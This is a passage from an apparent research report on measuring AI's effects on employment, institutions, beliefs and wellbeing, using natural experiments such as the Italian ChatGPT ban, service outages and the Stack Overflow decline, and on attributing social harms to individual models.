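Exposure scores predicted whether employment rose or fell for young workers, though not reliably. In the American data, early-career employment rose in about 60% of occupations in the least exposed fifth and about 30% of those in the most exposed fifth. Predicting growth in all of the first group and none of the second would have been right about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

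High exposure scores did not predict falling employment among older workers. Accountants aged 24 and 45 have the same score, yet employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

The amount of automation in the Claude data distinguishes occupations better. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered automation, complementary use and total use together, only automation was significantly linked to job losses among the youngest workers. Each standard deviation increase in automation was associated with about 10 percentage points lower employment. The link weakened steadily with age, and complementary use was associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40. This is the best evidence that what people use AI for matters more than how much they use it. But it is mostly not a forecast, because more than 60% of the study period had passed by the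 time Anthropic published its first usage data in February 2025.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index appeared later still. The shortfall for young workers had already reached 15% by July 2025, so neither test could have served as an early sign of it. A fair trial of GDPval would be to record a model's score for each of its 44 occupations on one date and compare the scores with hiring in those occupations over the next few years.

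Task scores also rise much faster than employment changes. If the time horizon doubled every seven months, the rate METR reports, it would roughly triple in 11 months. In the 11 months to June 2026, the employment shortfall grew from 15% to 19%. A developer therefore can't assume that doubling a model's score will double its effect on jobs.

### What a useful warning level would look like

A warning level based on task tests should apply to a named occupation and account for the labour of checking the model's output. For instance, a developer could raise an alert when its model saves at least a third of the labour in customer support, after subtracting the time employees spend checking the output and redoing the failures. Statisticians could use such an alert to decide which occupations to watch, and a false alarm would do little harm. The alert couldn't predict job losses, because it wouldn't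 account for demand or prices.

A later warning level could compare the hiring of young people in exposed occupations with that of people the same age in other occupations, because headcount and unemployment change more slowly. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, November 2026) reported that AI's effects on the US labour market may be appearing as slower hiring instead of higher unemployment. The necessary data already exist for the United States, and Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, announced a public dashboard that will update their main results every month.

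Anyone setting such a level should check how often it would have given a false alarm in the past. Call-centre employment has fallen year on year in only the latest eight of the 70 quarters since 2009. A rule that required two falls in a row would have given no false alarms and raised the alert six quarters before the latest reading. That record makes the rule look more reliable than it is, because it is easy to choose a good rule after seeing the data.

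The same kind of rule would have worked less well for young Americans. During the pandemic, hiring fell less in exposed occupations than in others, so the return to normal could have looked like damage from AI. A better rule would compare hiring with its pre-pandemic pattern and require any gap to last several quarters and appear in government data as well as in one payroll company's records. These conditions would delay the alert, perhaps by a year, while another group of graduates started looking for work.

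## Measuring the erosion of institutions

No single record shows whether a court, an agency or a newspaper still does its work well. Assessors have to rely on proxies such as waiting times, and the best proxy depends on how AI might weaken the institution. Ordinary AI use could do so in at least three ways. It could create more work than the institution can handle (overload). It could make effort a poor sign of sincerity or competence (loss of signal). It could also reduce the institution's need for people, which gives it less reason to answer to them (loss of dependence).

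### The loop between public and government

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee et al., 2026) describes government as a loop. People send demands and information to institutions by voting, suing, protesting or commenting on proposed rules. Institutions turn these into decisions and explain those decisions to the public, who then respond. The table lists seven ways AI could disrupt the loop, drawn from the paper, and adds a possible proxy for each.

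| Failure mode | What happens | Possible proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenization | Similar AI models narrow the range of arguments in public debate | Similarity between comments from different people |
| Belief reinforcement | Agreeable assistants make views harder to change | How often people change their answers in repeated surveys |
| Congested bureaucracy | AI-written submissions swamp staff | Cases received as a share of capacity |
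| Epistemic flood | Plausible content appears faster than anyone can check it | Hours between a false claim and its correction |
| Unauditable authority | Nobody can check how an AI system reached a decision | Share of decisions with a record that a court can review |
| Normative centralization | Governments import a developer's values along with its model | Share of public bodies that rely on one developer |
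| Power concentration | Institutions need citizens less and AI companies more | Share of state revenue that comes from taxing wages |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that all seven failures are already visible to some degree, but they support this mostly with individual cases and experiments rather than measurements of institutions over time. They also argue that better-behaved models would not prevent some of these failures. For example, even a perfectly honest model makes it easy to send an agency a thousand polite and accurate letters.

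### Overload

Writing to an agency takes effort, so agencies usually get no more letters than their staff can read. After the 2020 US election, activists sent local offices so many requests for public records that Maricopa County, Arizona, had to move staff from running elections to finding documents. They did this without generative AI, which would now let one person produce as many requests. Agencies could also be overloaded without coordination, if AI makes it easier for many people with genuine complaints to write.

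A small increase in cases can create a long backlog. An office that can handle 100 cases a day keeps up if it receives 95. If it receives 110, its backlog grows by 10 a day. After 250 working days, 2,500 cases are waiting, and a new one will wait 25 working days. If the number then falls back to 95 a day, the backlog shrinks by only five cases a day and takes another 500 working days to clear.

Waiting times give little warning that an office is nearing its capacity. In the simplest standard model of a queue, where cases arrive at random, the average time to finish a case is 1/(capacity − arrivals). For an office that can handle 100 cases a day, that is 0.05 days when 80 cases arrive each day, 0.2 days at 95 and a full day at 99. The ratio of arrivals to capacity is a better early sign because it rises steadily while the delay is still short.

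A backlog can also shrink while the office wrongly rejects genuine cases. Suppose 15 of the 110 daily cases are AI-generated and have no merit. The office installs a filter that removes 12 of these but also rejects 5% of the 95 genuine cases. The load falls to about 93 a day and the backlog shrinks, but nearly 1,200 people a year lose a hearing they were entitled to. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect some agencies to respond with fees or more complex forms, which would most hurt people with the fewest resources. An assessor should therefore track rejections, and successful appeals against them, alongside the backlog.

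Extra work is not always a sign of harm. If the additional applications succeed as often as earlier ones did, AI has probably helped people claim what they were already owed, and the office needs more staff.

Scientific journals face a similar limit. A journal that receives 1,000 papers a year and wants three reviews of each needs 3,000 reviews. If submissions rise by half and the pool of reviewers stays the same, each reviewer has to do 50% more work. Editors could track how many people they have to invite for each completed review, since this number would probably rise before publication slowed. The press is limited by the time available to check facts.

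Institutions can also change how they gather opinions. In 2024, Taiwan asked 447 randomly selected citizens how to deal with adverts that used deepfakes of public figures. Such a panel is hard to flood because nobody can volunteer for it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that a law followed and that these adverts fell by 94% within a year. The fall is evidence that the law worked, but not that a panel could replace a system open to everyone.

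### Loss of signal

Officials often treat a detailed letter as a sign that the writer cares a lot or knows the subject. Suppose 1,000 people comment on a planned road that would badly affect 100 of them. Without AI, 60 of those 100 write a detailed letter, and so do 45 of the other 900, so 57% of the detailed letters (60 of 105) come from people who would be badly affected. If AI raises the numbers to 90 and 720, that share falls to 11% (90 of 810), close to the 10% of all commenters who would be badly affected.

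Every one of those letters could be honest and come from a real person, so checking identities would not restore the signal. The most direct proxy for the signal's value is how well it still predicts what it used to. An employer could check each year whether its ratings of application letters still correlate with how well new staff perform. The correlation would understate how useful the letters are, because the employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed, but a fall in it would still be a warning.

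The best data so far come from the courts. A citation in a legal brief used to be good evidence that a lawyer had found the case and read it. In June 2023, the New York judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned two lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The researcher Damien Charlotin now keeps a public database of court decisions involving AI-invented material, called *AI Hallucination Cases*.

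The totals below come from a mailing-list post by Jones (2025), Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), the blog post *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) and the company Vaquill.

| Date | Decisions in the database | New entries per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July 2025 | 212 | – |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 3.0 |
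| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The total number of recorded cases with invented citations grew tenfold in 15 months, but the rate of new entries stopped rising in mid-2026. Lawyers may have been checking more carefully, AI models may have been inventing fewer citations, or judges may have stopped writing about every instance. Meanwhile, AI use probably grew. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The share of AI-assisted filings with invented citations may therefore have fallen, but a count of cases can't establish this.

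The count also varies by source. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compares three totals for the United States in early June 2026. Charlotin had 1,058 cases, while the legal databases Lexis and Westlaw had flagged 889 and 797, respectively. All three include only cases where somebody noticed the problem and a court wrote about it. Courts could get a much better measure by checking every citation in a random sample of filings. If 1% of filings contained an invented case, a sample of 2,000 would estimate that rate to within about half a percentage point.

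About 60% of the American cases in Charlotin's database involved people without lawyers, but lawyers make the same mistake. A senior British prosecutor cited an invented case in the High Court, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026). The Guardian understood that the invented case came from an AI answer to an internet search.

The legal system has adapted to some extent. Castel attached a copy of one invented case to the 2023 ruling, and Westlaw and Lexis added its text to their databases, with links to other invented cases. They removed the case within days and now attach warnings to rulings that mention invented cases. By June 2026, only one other court had cited the invented case, in a decision about disciplining a lawyer. Florida's Supreme Court has changed its rules to require people who file documents to verify their citations. These measures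 protect the record, but they take time, and judges complain that invented cases distract them from the merits of real ones.

### Expertise and judgement

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2025) call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They use "institution" to mean the shared norms and values of a field such as law or medicine, not an organisation such as a particular court. They argue that AI damages institutions even when people use it as intended. It undermines expertise because staff stop practising their skills and passing them on. It removes the points in a decision at which someone might reflect or object. It also isolates people, who then have fewer chances to develop a shared purpose.

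One argument is that AI harms expertise whether its answers are right or wrong. Right answers make human skills seem less necessary, so people lose them, while wrong answers create extra work for the people who correct them. But the same could be true of many tools that take over skilled work, and institutions have survived many of them. The argument needs evidence on how much skill people lose and whether they gain other skills instead.

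Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects that Hartzog and Silbey's paper never specifies a baseline. According to the abstract in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he thinks they implicitly compare AI with institutions as they should work rather than as they do. For someone who can't afford a lawyer, the realistic alternative to flawed AI advice may be no advice.

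Paul Horwitz, who reviewed the exchange for the legal site Jotwell in April 2026, considers this objection somewhat beside the point. He values the paper for treating institutions as social processes and not just as producers of rulings or degrees, but argues that public trust and respect for institutional roles were declining long before generative AI, which may only be accelerating the decline. Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, praises the paper but thinks its critique applies to generative AI, not to every possible kind of AI.

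Experiments could settle part of this dispute. A law firm could ask each year's new lawyers to find the errors in a brief without AI, and see whether scores fall over time. Researchers could address Perlman's objection by comparing how people fare in court with a lawyer, with AI advice and with no help. They could also track how many junior lawyers firms employ, because if firms hire fewer now, there will be fewer experienced lawyers to become judges in twenty years.

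### Loss of dependence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing power. Economies, cultures and states currently serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people's labour and cooperation. If AI replaces that labour, both kinds of influence weaken. AI may also be more effective than people at pursuing harmful incentives that already exist, such as profit from addictive products.

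Losing influence in one area can cause people to lose it in others, for example when companies use wealth from AI to lobby for weaker regulation. Kulveit and colleagues think this process could end with people unable to secure even their basic needs.

States depend on citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials, and some of those people can refuse an unjust order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to a "rentier state", which is funded by income such as oil revenue and tends to answer less to its citizens. The comparison is suggestive, but oil does not always have this effect. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and remained one. It may therefore be most dangerous for a state to stop depending on its citizens where institutions are already weak.

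Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring this erosion by tracking labour's and AI's shares of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation, as a proxy for whether people can understand it. In the United States, labour's share has stayed at around 60% for over a century.

It would also be useful to track the sources of government revenue. Suppose a government gets $60 of every $100 from taxing wages. If wage tax revenue falls by a fifth and taxes on AI profits make up the difference, total revenue is unchanged but the share from wages falls to 48%. The government would then have less reason to listen to workers, but it might still do so, so an assessor would also need to measure how often policy follows public opinion.

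Changes in what officials use AI for are easier to date. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give the example of a court that moves from using AI for research memos to bail recommendations. They propose that such a change automatically trigger safeguards, including human approval and a right of appeal.

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, questions whether everyone would lose power. It argues that people would still own the companies and could tax AI income, and that the leaders of powerful states could use honest AI advisers to protect their own position. The post concludes that the convincing versions of the scenario either require AI that doesn't do what people want or end with a few people holding most of the power. Whether everyone loses power or a few owners and officials keep it matters a great deal for humanity's survival, but less for measuring institutions,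 because in both cases courts and legislatures are no longer accountable to most citizens.

The post also argues that people can respond as gradual problems emerge. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, include only feedback that makes matters worse, and so describe a society sliding into catastrophe without serious opposition. The courts' response to invented citations is a small example of the corrective feedback Jedlička has in mind. But a government that gradually listens less to its citizens leaves no evidence as easy to verify as an invented case. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues share Bales's worry that the damage may weaken society's capacity to respond.

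### What the indicators miss

Surveys are slow to detect a gradual decline. If a pollster asks 1,000 people a year whether they trust the courts, the difference between two surveys has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points. If trust falls by one point a year, the drop will take more than four years to exceed that margin.

Part of the decline may also have nothing to do with AI. If trust was falling by one point a year and then begins to fall by 1.5, it will drop 15 points in a decade, but only five of those points are beyond the earlier trend, and even those could have another cause. Assessors therefore need records from well before 2022, but many institutions never kept figures on measures such as reviewer load.

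Lower trust isn't always bad. People may trust a court less because they have learned that it is corrupt, in which case the court was already failing when trust was high. Publishing a trust index could also change the trust it measures. Jedlička gives the example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Some people might similarly ignore a ruling after learning that others have lost faith in the courts.

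The hardest problem is that people disagree about what a healthy institution is. Suppose a small-claims court uses AI to draft its rulings and cuts the average wait from ten months to two. Under Perlman's approach, the shorter wait would count as a benefit to weigh against any errors. Hartzog and Silbey would see a loss of human judgement even if the error rate stayed the same. No proxy can settle that disagreement, so an assessor should publish the wait, the error rate and the amount of human review separately instead of combining them into one score.

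## Detecting harm after release with observational data

If court backlogs grow or public trust falls after an AI product comes out, that doesn't show that AI is the cause. The surest way to find out would be to deny AI to a random half of the population for several years, which nobody can do. Researchers instead look for natural experiments, events that leave some people without AI for reasons unrelated to the outcome under study. Economists use these to study employment, and others now use them to study beliefs, wellbeing and public knowledge.

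### A sudden ban

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from 1 April 2023 until late that month. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) uses public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare developers in Italy with developers in Austria and France. Its method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in the affected one.

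Among developers who listed an employer or other organisation, about 2.4% released software on a typical day. In the first two working days of the ban, that share rose by 0.2 percentage points in Austria and France and fell by 1 point in Italy. The estimated effect is −1.2 points, or half the usual rate. This assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the ban, Italy's share would have changed by the same amount as the share in Austria and France. That can't be observed directly, but the groups had behaved very similarly in the days before the ban.

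The result was fragile, amounting to about 23 fewer days with a release in total across some 960 Italian developers. Kreitmeir and Raschky's main table has 16 estimates of the ban's effect, covering four measures of output, two groups of developers and two periods. Only this one was statistically significant. If the ban had no effect, 16 independent tests would still have a 56% chance of producing at least one statistically significant result.

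A year later the same economists replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 users and adds Spain to the comparison. The new version reversed the direction of the headline finding. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to be active in the two working days after the ban, while experienced developers showed no overall change. Developers could still use GitHub Copilot, Claude and Bard, so neither paper measures the effect of losing AI altogether.

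A closely matched comparison group helps separate the effect of a ban from the effects of other events. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, compared Italian financial analysts with foreign analysts who covered the same firms, so that news about a firm would affect both groups. The Italians used less AI during the ban and issued fewer earnings forecasts. If a ban caused a change, the change should reverse when the ban ends, so *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of Italian developers, examines the periods before, during and after the ban.

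### Outages

ChatGPT outages cut off users for a few hours at times nobody chose, so researchers can estimate the tool's effects by comparing outages with other periods. The key assumption is that outages don't tend to happen at unusual times. That could be false if, for example, a burst of financial news overloaded the service and also changed trading.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* that stock trading declined during outages. Lee puts the decline at roughly 6% across eight major outages in 2023 in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*. Cheng and colleagues also found that AI-assisted trading made share prices more informative in the long run.

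*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) reached a less favourable conclusion from 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024. It compared each outage with the same time of day on the five previous trading days. During outages, trading by private investors fell by 5.6%, and their opinions, inferred mainly from unusual trading volume, diverged more. Market-level volatility, the part of price swings that stocks share, fell by 27.5%. This suggests that ChatGPT normally pushes investors towards the same view at the same time, so their mistakes add up instead of cancelling out.

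This study of ChatGPT outages is one of the few natural experiments on a diffuse harm to beliefs, and it found a group effect that nobody could see in a single conversation. However, it had no records linking any investor's trades to their use of ChatGPT. It has about 1.6 million five-minute stock observations but only 21 outages, and one unusual day can affect thousands of those observations at once.

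Outages show what people do when they suddenly lose AI, which can differ from what they would have done without ever having had it. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, assembled a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers and matched it with records of automated cryptocurrency trading. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of traders releasing new trading programs fell by about a third, then rebounded by the third day. Programs already in use kept trading. Wu also cites evidence that customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for months kept their faster pace when it went down. A false belief someone picked up from a chatbot last year would presumably also persist through an outage, so this design can't detect it.

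### Access in stages

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004, spread to other American colleges in stages and opened to the public in September 2006 (Medical Xpress, 2022). *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared students at colleges that had Facebook with students at colleges that did not have it yet. It found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health and made them more likely to report that poor mental health had hurt their academic work. The evidence suggests that students were comparing themselves unfavourably with others.

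The design assumes that student mental health at colleges which got Facebook early was not already changing differently from that at other colleges. Harvard students may well have had better or worse mental health than other students, but that would bias the result only if the gap would have changed even without Facebook.

Facebook is the closest precedent for a diffuse harm from AI, since it affected many ordinary users and nobody intended the damage. ChatGPT was available in most countries from the start, so it offers no comparable staggered rollout, but individual AI features are sometimes released in some countries before others. In 2023 the petition site Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) found that the tool changed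 how people wrote petitions but not the petitions' outcomes. Eleven weeks is long enough to detect a change in writing, but probably too short to learn whether officials start ignoring petitions that all sound alike.

### Paying people to stop

Researchers can also pay a random selection of volunteers to give up a product for a few weeks, then compare them with volunteers who kept it. Economists have done this with Facebook. The design assumes that volunteers don't switch to a rival product and that people who accept the money resemble those who refuse it. The second assumption is doubtful if the most dependent users refuse. Because the rest of society still uses AI, the design also misses any harm that depends on how many people use it.

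This design is much less established for chatbots. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) is a diary study of knowledge workers who went without language models. Diaries can reveal harms that researchers hadn't thought to measure, but estimating an effect requires a comparison group.

Denying people AI for an hour is much easier than denying it to them for years. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, randomly assigned undergraduates to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay with or without AI. Students who had used AI did better on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted for those who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. This is good evidence against the idea that AI always harms learning, but it can't show what happens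 to students who use AI for every essay over four years.

### Comparison with unaffected sites

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers publicly answer one another's questions. Its weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Activity had already been declining for years, so *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites. Two served programmers in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was officially unavailable, and two covered mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at.

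Relative to these sites, posting on Stack Overflow was down 25% after six months and 15% on average over the period. The method again assumes parallel trends. The researchers consider 25% a lower bound, because ChatGPT probably reduced activity on the comparison sites as well. Votes on posts hardly changed, and posting fell among beginners and experts alike, so the decline was not limited to low-quality posts.

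The mix of questions changed over a longer period. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) had an AI model grade a sample of Stack Overflow questions, mostly about the programming language Python. Three years after ChatGPT's release, basic questions had fallen from about 33% to 6.7% of the total, and advanced ones had risen from 15% to 53.8%. The number of advanced questions may still have fallen, because the total was shrinking. If the total fell by 90%, there would be 64% fewer advanced questions. PPC Land reports that monthly questions dropped from 207,000 in March 2014 to about 1,400 in July 2026.

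Programmers may be better off, since they now get answers faster. But the public store of answers could be harmed, because private chats aren't added to it.

Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for wellbeing in *Disrupted Companionship*, which covers 19 occasions when a company shut down, restricted or altered an AI companion. They analysed 7.1 million posts and comments from Reddit communities devoted to these products, and used communities about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for wider trends. After a typical disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1%. The odds of suicidal expression rose by 11.5%, though the uncertainty range includes zero.

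Some of this increase may have come from distressed users posting more rather than from users becoming more distressed. Do and colleagues also selected some events partly because users had complained, which would make disruptions look worse than they usually are. The study measures the harm of losing a companion, so it suggests that some users depend on these products but doesn't show whether they would have been happier never having had one.

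### Measuring who uses AI

All these designs require a measure of how much people use AI. Surveys miss people who don't admit to using it, and each company's logs cover only its own products. For written work, researchers can look for excess vocabulary, meaning words that have become more common than earlier trends predict. Kobak and colleagues did this for biomedical abstracts in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024).

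Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, improved the method. In December 2025, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in their collection, while the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33%. If *b* is the share of abstracts written with AI's help, and every one of those contained the word, then

0.50 = 0.33 × (1 − *b*) + 1 × *b*

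which gives *b* = 0.17/0.67, or 25%. Some AI-assisted abstracts won't contain the word, so the true share must be at least that high. Holzwarth and colleagues then searched for any of a large set of such words, so that almost every AI-assisted text would contain at least one. They estimated that 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers showed signs of AI by the end of 2025. Their estimate for full papers in 2024 was 52%, while studies that used only the simple gap between observed and predicted frequency had found 12% to 16%.

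The 89% includes papers where AI only polished a paragraph, and we can't tell from it which papers those are. It also doesn't measure harm. The estimate for 2025 was 72% in countries where most people aren't native English speakers and 37% in countries where most are, which suggests that many researchers use AI to overcome a language barrier.

The method also gets less reliable with time, because it requires knowing how people would write if AI did not exist. If people had picked up the habit of using "these" from AI, and now used it in 40% of the abstracts they wrote themselves, the minimum share in the example would fall from 25% to 17%. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, found a similar habit in unscripted podcasts. Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, speakers on science and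 technology podcasts used "delve", a word ChatGPT favoured, about 44% more than expected.

By the end of the period studied, "delve" had fallen below its expected level. People had learned to recognise it as a sign of AI, and newer models used it less. Anyone tracking AI's influence by that word alone would conclude that it had vanished, even though "meticulous" and "showcase" were still unusually common. Researchers therefore have to keep updating their word lists, which makes estimates from different years harder to compare.

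### How many people a study needs

Small effects require enormous samples. Suppose half the public holds an opinion, and a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a change of *d* at the usual 5% significance level. The number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / *d*²

| Change in opinion | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,600 |
| 1 point | 39,000 |
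| 0.5 points | 157,000 |
| 0.1 points | 3.9 million |

Detecting an effect a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many people. A change of 0.1 points is realistic, since it would result if a tenth of the public consulted a chatbot that moved their opinion by one point. It also matters, because it amounts to 200,000 people in a country with 200 million adults. But paying 3.9 million people $100 each to give up AI would cost $390 million.

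Difference-in-differences needs even more people if each survey uses a new sample, because all four averages (two groups, before and after) are uncertain. Each average would require 7.8 million people. Interviewing the same people both times reduces this to about 780,000 per group if their two answers have a correlation of 0.9.

Larger samples don't remove the effect of events that influence a whole country. If opinion in every country drifts randomly by about half a point between surveys, a comparison of two countries can't detect a 0.1-point effect even with perfect data on every citizen. Averaging out the drift would take about 390 pairs of countries, far more than exist. For the same reason, complete election results aren't enough to show that a chatbot shifted a vote by 0.1 points. Researchers need many separate places or times where access differed, and 21 outages or one Italian ban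 provide few.

### What spoils the comparison

Once nearly everyone uses a technology, researchers lose the comparison group of non-users. The share of American adults on social media rose from 5% in 2005 to 79% in 2019, according to the American Economic Association's *Social media and depression*, so the Facebook study would have been impossible a few years later. If 89% of biomedical papers now show signs of AI, the other 11% probably come from unusual authors. Researchers can still compare heavy users with light users, but people choose how much to use AI, and loneliness may lead some of them to talk to chatbots more.

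People also evade bans. On the first working day of Italy's ban, Italians searched far more for VPNs, which can hide a user's location. Over that week, use of a hard-to-block route into the anonymity network Tor rose by about 9%. If 40% of users get around a ban, the measured effect is 60% of the real one, and a study needs nearly three times as many people to detect it as it would if everyone complied.

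Effects can spill over to people who don't use AI. In an experiment by Yakura and colleagues, 496 people played a picture game with a chatbot that used particular words, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When they later described new pictures without the chatbot, they used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Their friends could then pick up the word. If the comparison group experiences half the effect, difference-in-differences will miss that half.

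Evasion and spillover make an effect look smaller than it is, so finding no effect is weak reassurance. Other events that happen at the same time can bias the result in either direction. Italy's ban began a week before Easter, and the period of the Stack Overflow comparison includes Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which affected one of the comparison sites. Repeating the analysis with a false date is a useful check. Yakura and colleagues tried 28 earlier dates and found no comparable change in the words that ChatGPT favours.

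### Which harms these designs can find, and when

These designs work best on harms that are large, appear quickly and are recorded automatically. Researchers used them to detect the decline in public answers on Stack Overflow within months, and could probably use them to detect distress within weeks of a change to a companion product. But early results can be unreliable. Kreitmeir and Raschky had a result within three weeks of the Italian ban, and about a year later replaced it with one that pointed in the opposite direction.

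Researchers can detect harm to mental health from ordinary use if access varies across many places, as it did with Facebook. The result on Facebook came 16 years after it opened to the public, but much of that delay was avoidable because the rollout was over by 2006. A developer could get a result sooner by introducing a new AI feature in randomly chosen regions first and measuring wellbeing in all regions from the start. Outside researchers could check the result if they had access to the data.

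Slow changes in opinion or in trust in institutions are the hardest to detect. A survey with 10,000 people in each group can reliably detect a difference of about two percentage points. If AI moved an opinion by 0.2 points a year, the difference would take ten years to become that large, and by then there might be hardly anyone left to compare against whom AI had not influenced. Even a clear result would usually show the effect of AI in general rather than of any one model, because people who lose access to one model can switch to another.

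## Attributing a social harm to one AI model

A regulator who wants to hold an AI company responsible for a social harm has to answer three questions: whether AI contributed to the harm, how much of the harm AI caused, and how much of that share is due to the company's model. Natural experiments, such as outages and bans, can help with the first question. Epidemiologists, climate scientists and courts have methods for the other two, but developed them for harms with simpler causes.

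### The attributable fraction

Epidemiologists measure how much of a disease a cause is responsible for with the attributable fraction, which is the share of cases that would not have occurred if nobody had been exposed to the cause. Morton Levin introduced the most popular formula in 1953, as *An Intuitive Approach to Understanding the Attributable Fraction of Disease* recounts, to estimate how much lung cancer was due to smoking. If *p* is the share of people exposed and RR is the relative risk (the risk with exposure divided by the risk without it), then

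attributable fraction = *p*(RR − 1) / (1 + *p*(RR − 1))

Suppose 300 of 1,000 people use chatbots, and 10% of people would develop severe anxiety without them. If chatbots raise users' risk to 12%, the relative risk is 1.2. There will be 70 cases among the 700 non-users and 36 among the users, instead of the 30 there would have been without chatbots. Chatbots therefore cause six of the 106 cases, or 5.7%.

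Now suppose five companies have equally popular and equally harmful chatbots. The table shows how the number of cases would change if one or all of them acted.

| Action | Cases per 1,000 people | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 106 | – |
| All five companies withdraw their chatbots | 100 | −5.7% |
| One withdraws, and its users give up chatbots | 104.8 | −1.1% |
| One withdraws, and nine in ten of its users switch to another | 105.9 | −0.1% |
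| One improves its chatbot, cutting the relative risk to 1.05 | 105.1 | −0.8% |

An equal split gives each company 1.1% of the cases, but a company that withdrew would probably prevent only a tenth of its share. It would do far more good by improving its chatbot, because its users would stay and benefit. Epidemiologists already make comparisons like the one in the last row. For example, because nobody can have zero blood pressure, they compare people's actual blood pressure with the level that carries the least risk.

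Levin's formula can give a badly wrong answer when the people who use chatbots were already at higher risk. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 people are lonely. Without chatbots, 30% of lonely people and 5% of the others would develop severe anxiety, which is still 100 cases. If 150 lonely people and 150 others use chatbots, and chatbots multiply everyone's risk by 1.2, there will be 110.5 cases, and the true fraction is 9.5%. A researcher who compared users with non-users would find a relative risk of 3.1 and put the fraction at 39%. Putting the correct relative risk of 1.2 into Levin's formula gives 5.7%, which is too low. *Bias assessment and correction for Levin’s population attributable fraction* (Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) recommends a different formula, which uses the share of cases who used chatbots instead of the share of the population who did. Here it gives the right answer,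 but it requires knowing which of the anxious people used chatbots.

Attributable fractions also aren't shares of blame, because the fractions for different causes can add up to more than 100%. If a chatbot harms only people who are isolated, removing either the chatbot or the isolation would prevent the same cases, so those cases count in full toward both fractions. A company therefore can't reduce its chatbot's fraction by showing that isolation has a large one.

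### Attributing extreme weather

Climate scientists estimate the effect of greenhouse gas emissions on the chance of a particular heatwave or flood. They simulate the climate many times with human emissions and many times without, and count how often an event that severe occurs. If it occurs in 4% of simulated years with emissions and 1% without, emissions are responsible for three-quarters of the risk. Stott, Stone and Allen used this approach on Europe's 2003 heatwave and concluded that human influence had very likely at least doubled the risk.

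To do the same for an election result or a fall in trust in the courts, researchers would need a simulation of society that reliably reproduces what happens without AI. Climate models rest on known physics, and researchers can check them against long records, but simulated populations still get the size of ordinary persuasion effects wrong.

Dividing responsibility between companies would be harder too. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, so a company's emissions are a reasonable measure of its contribution. The number of chatbot conversations is a poorer measure because some kinds are more likely to cause harm than others. In Anthropic's data, conversations about relationships were many times more likely to have disempowerment potential than those about software, so a company with twice as many conversations as another could easily do less harm.

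### Market-share liability

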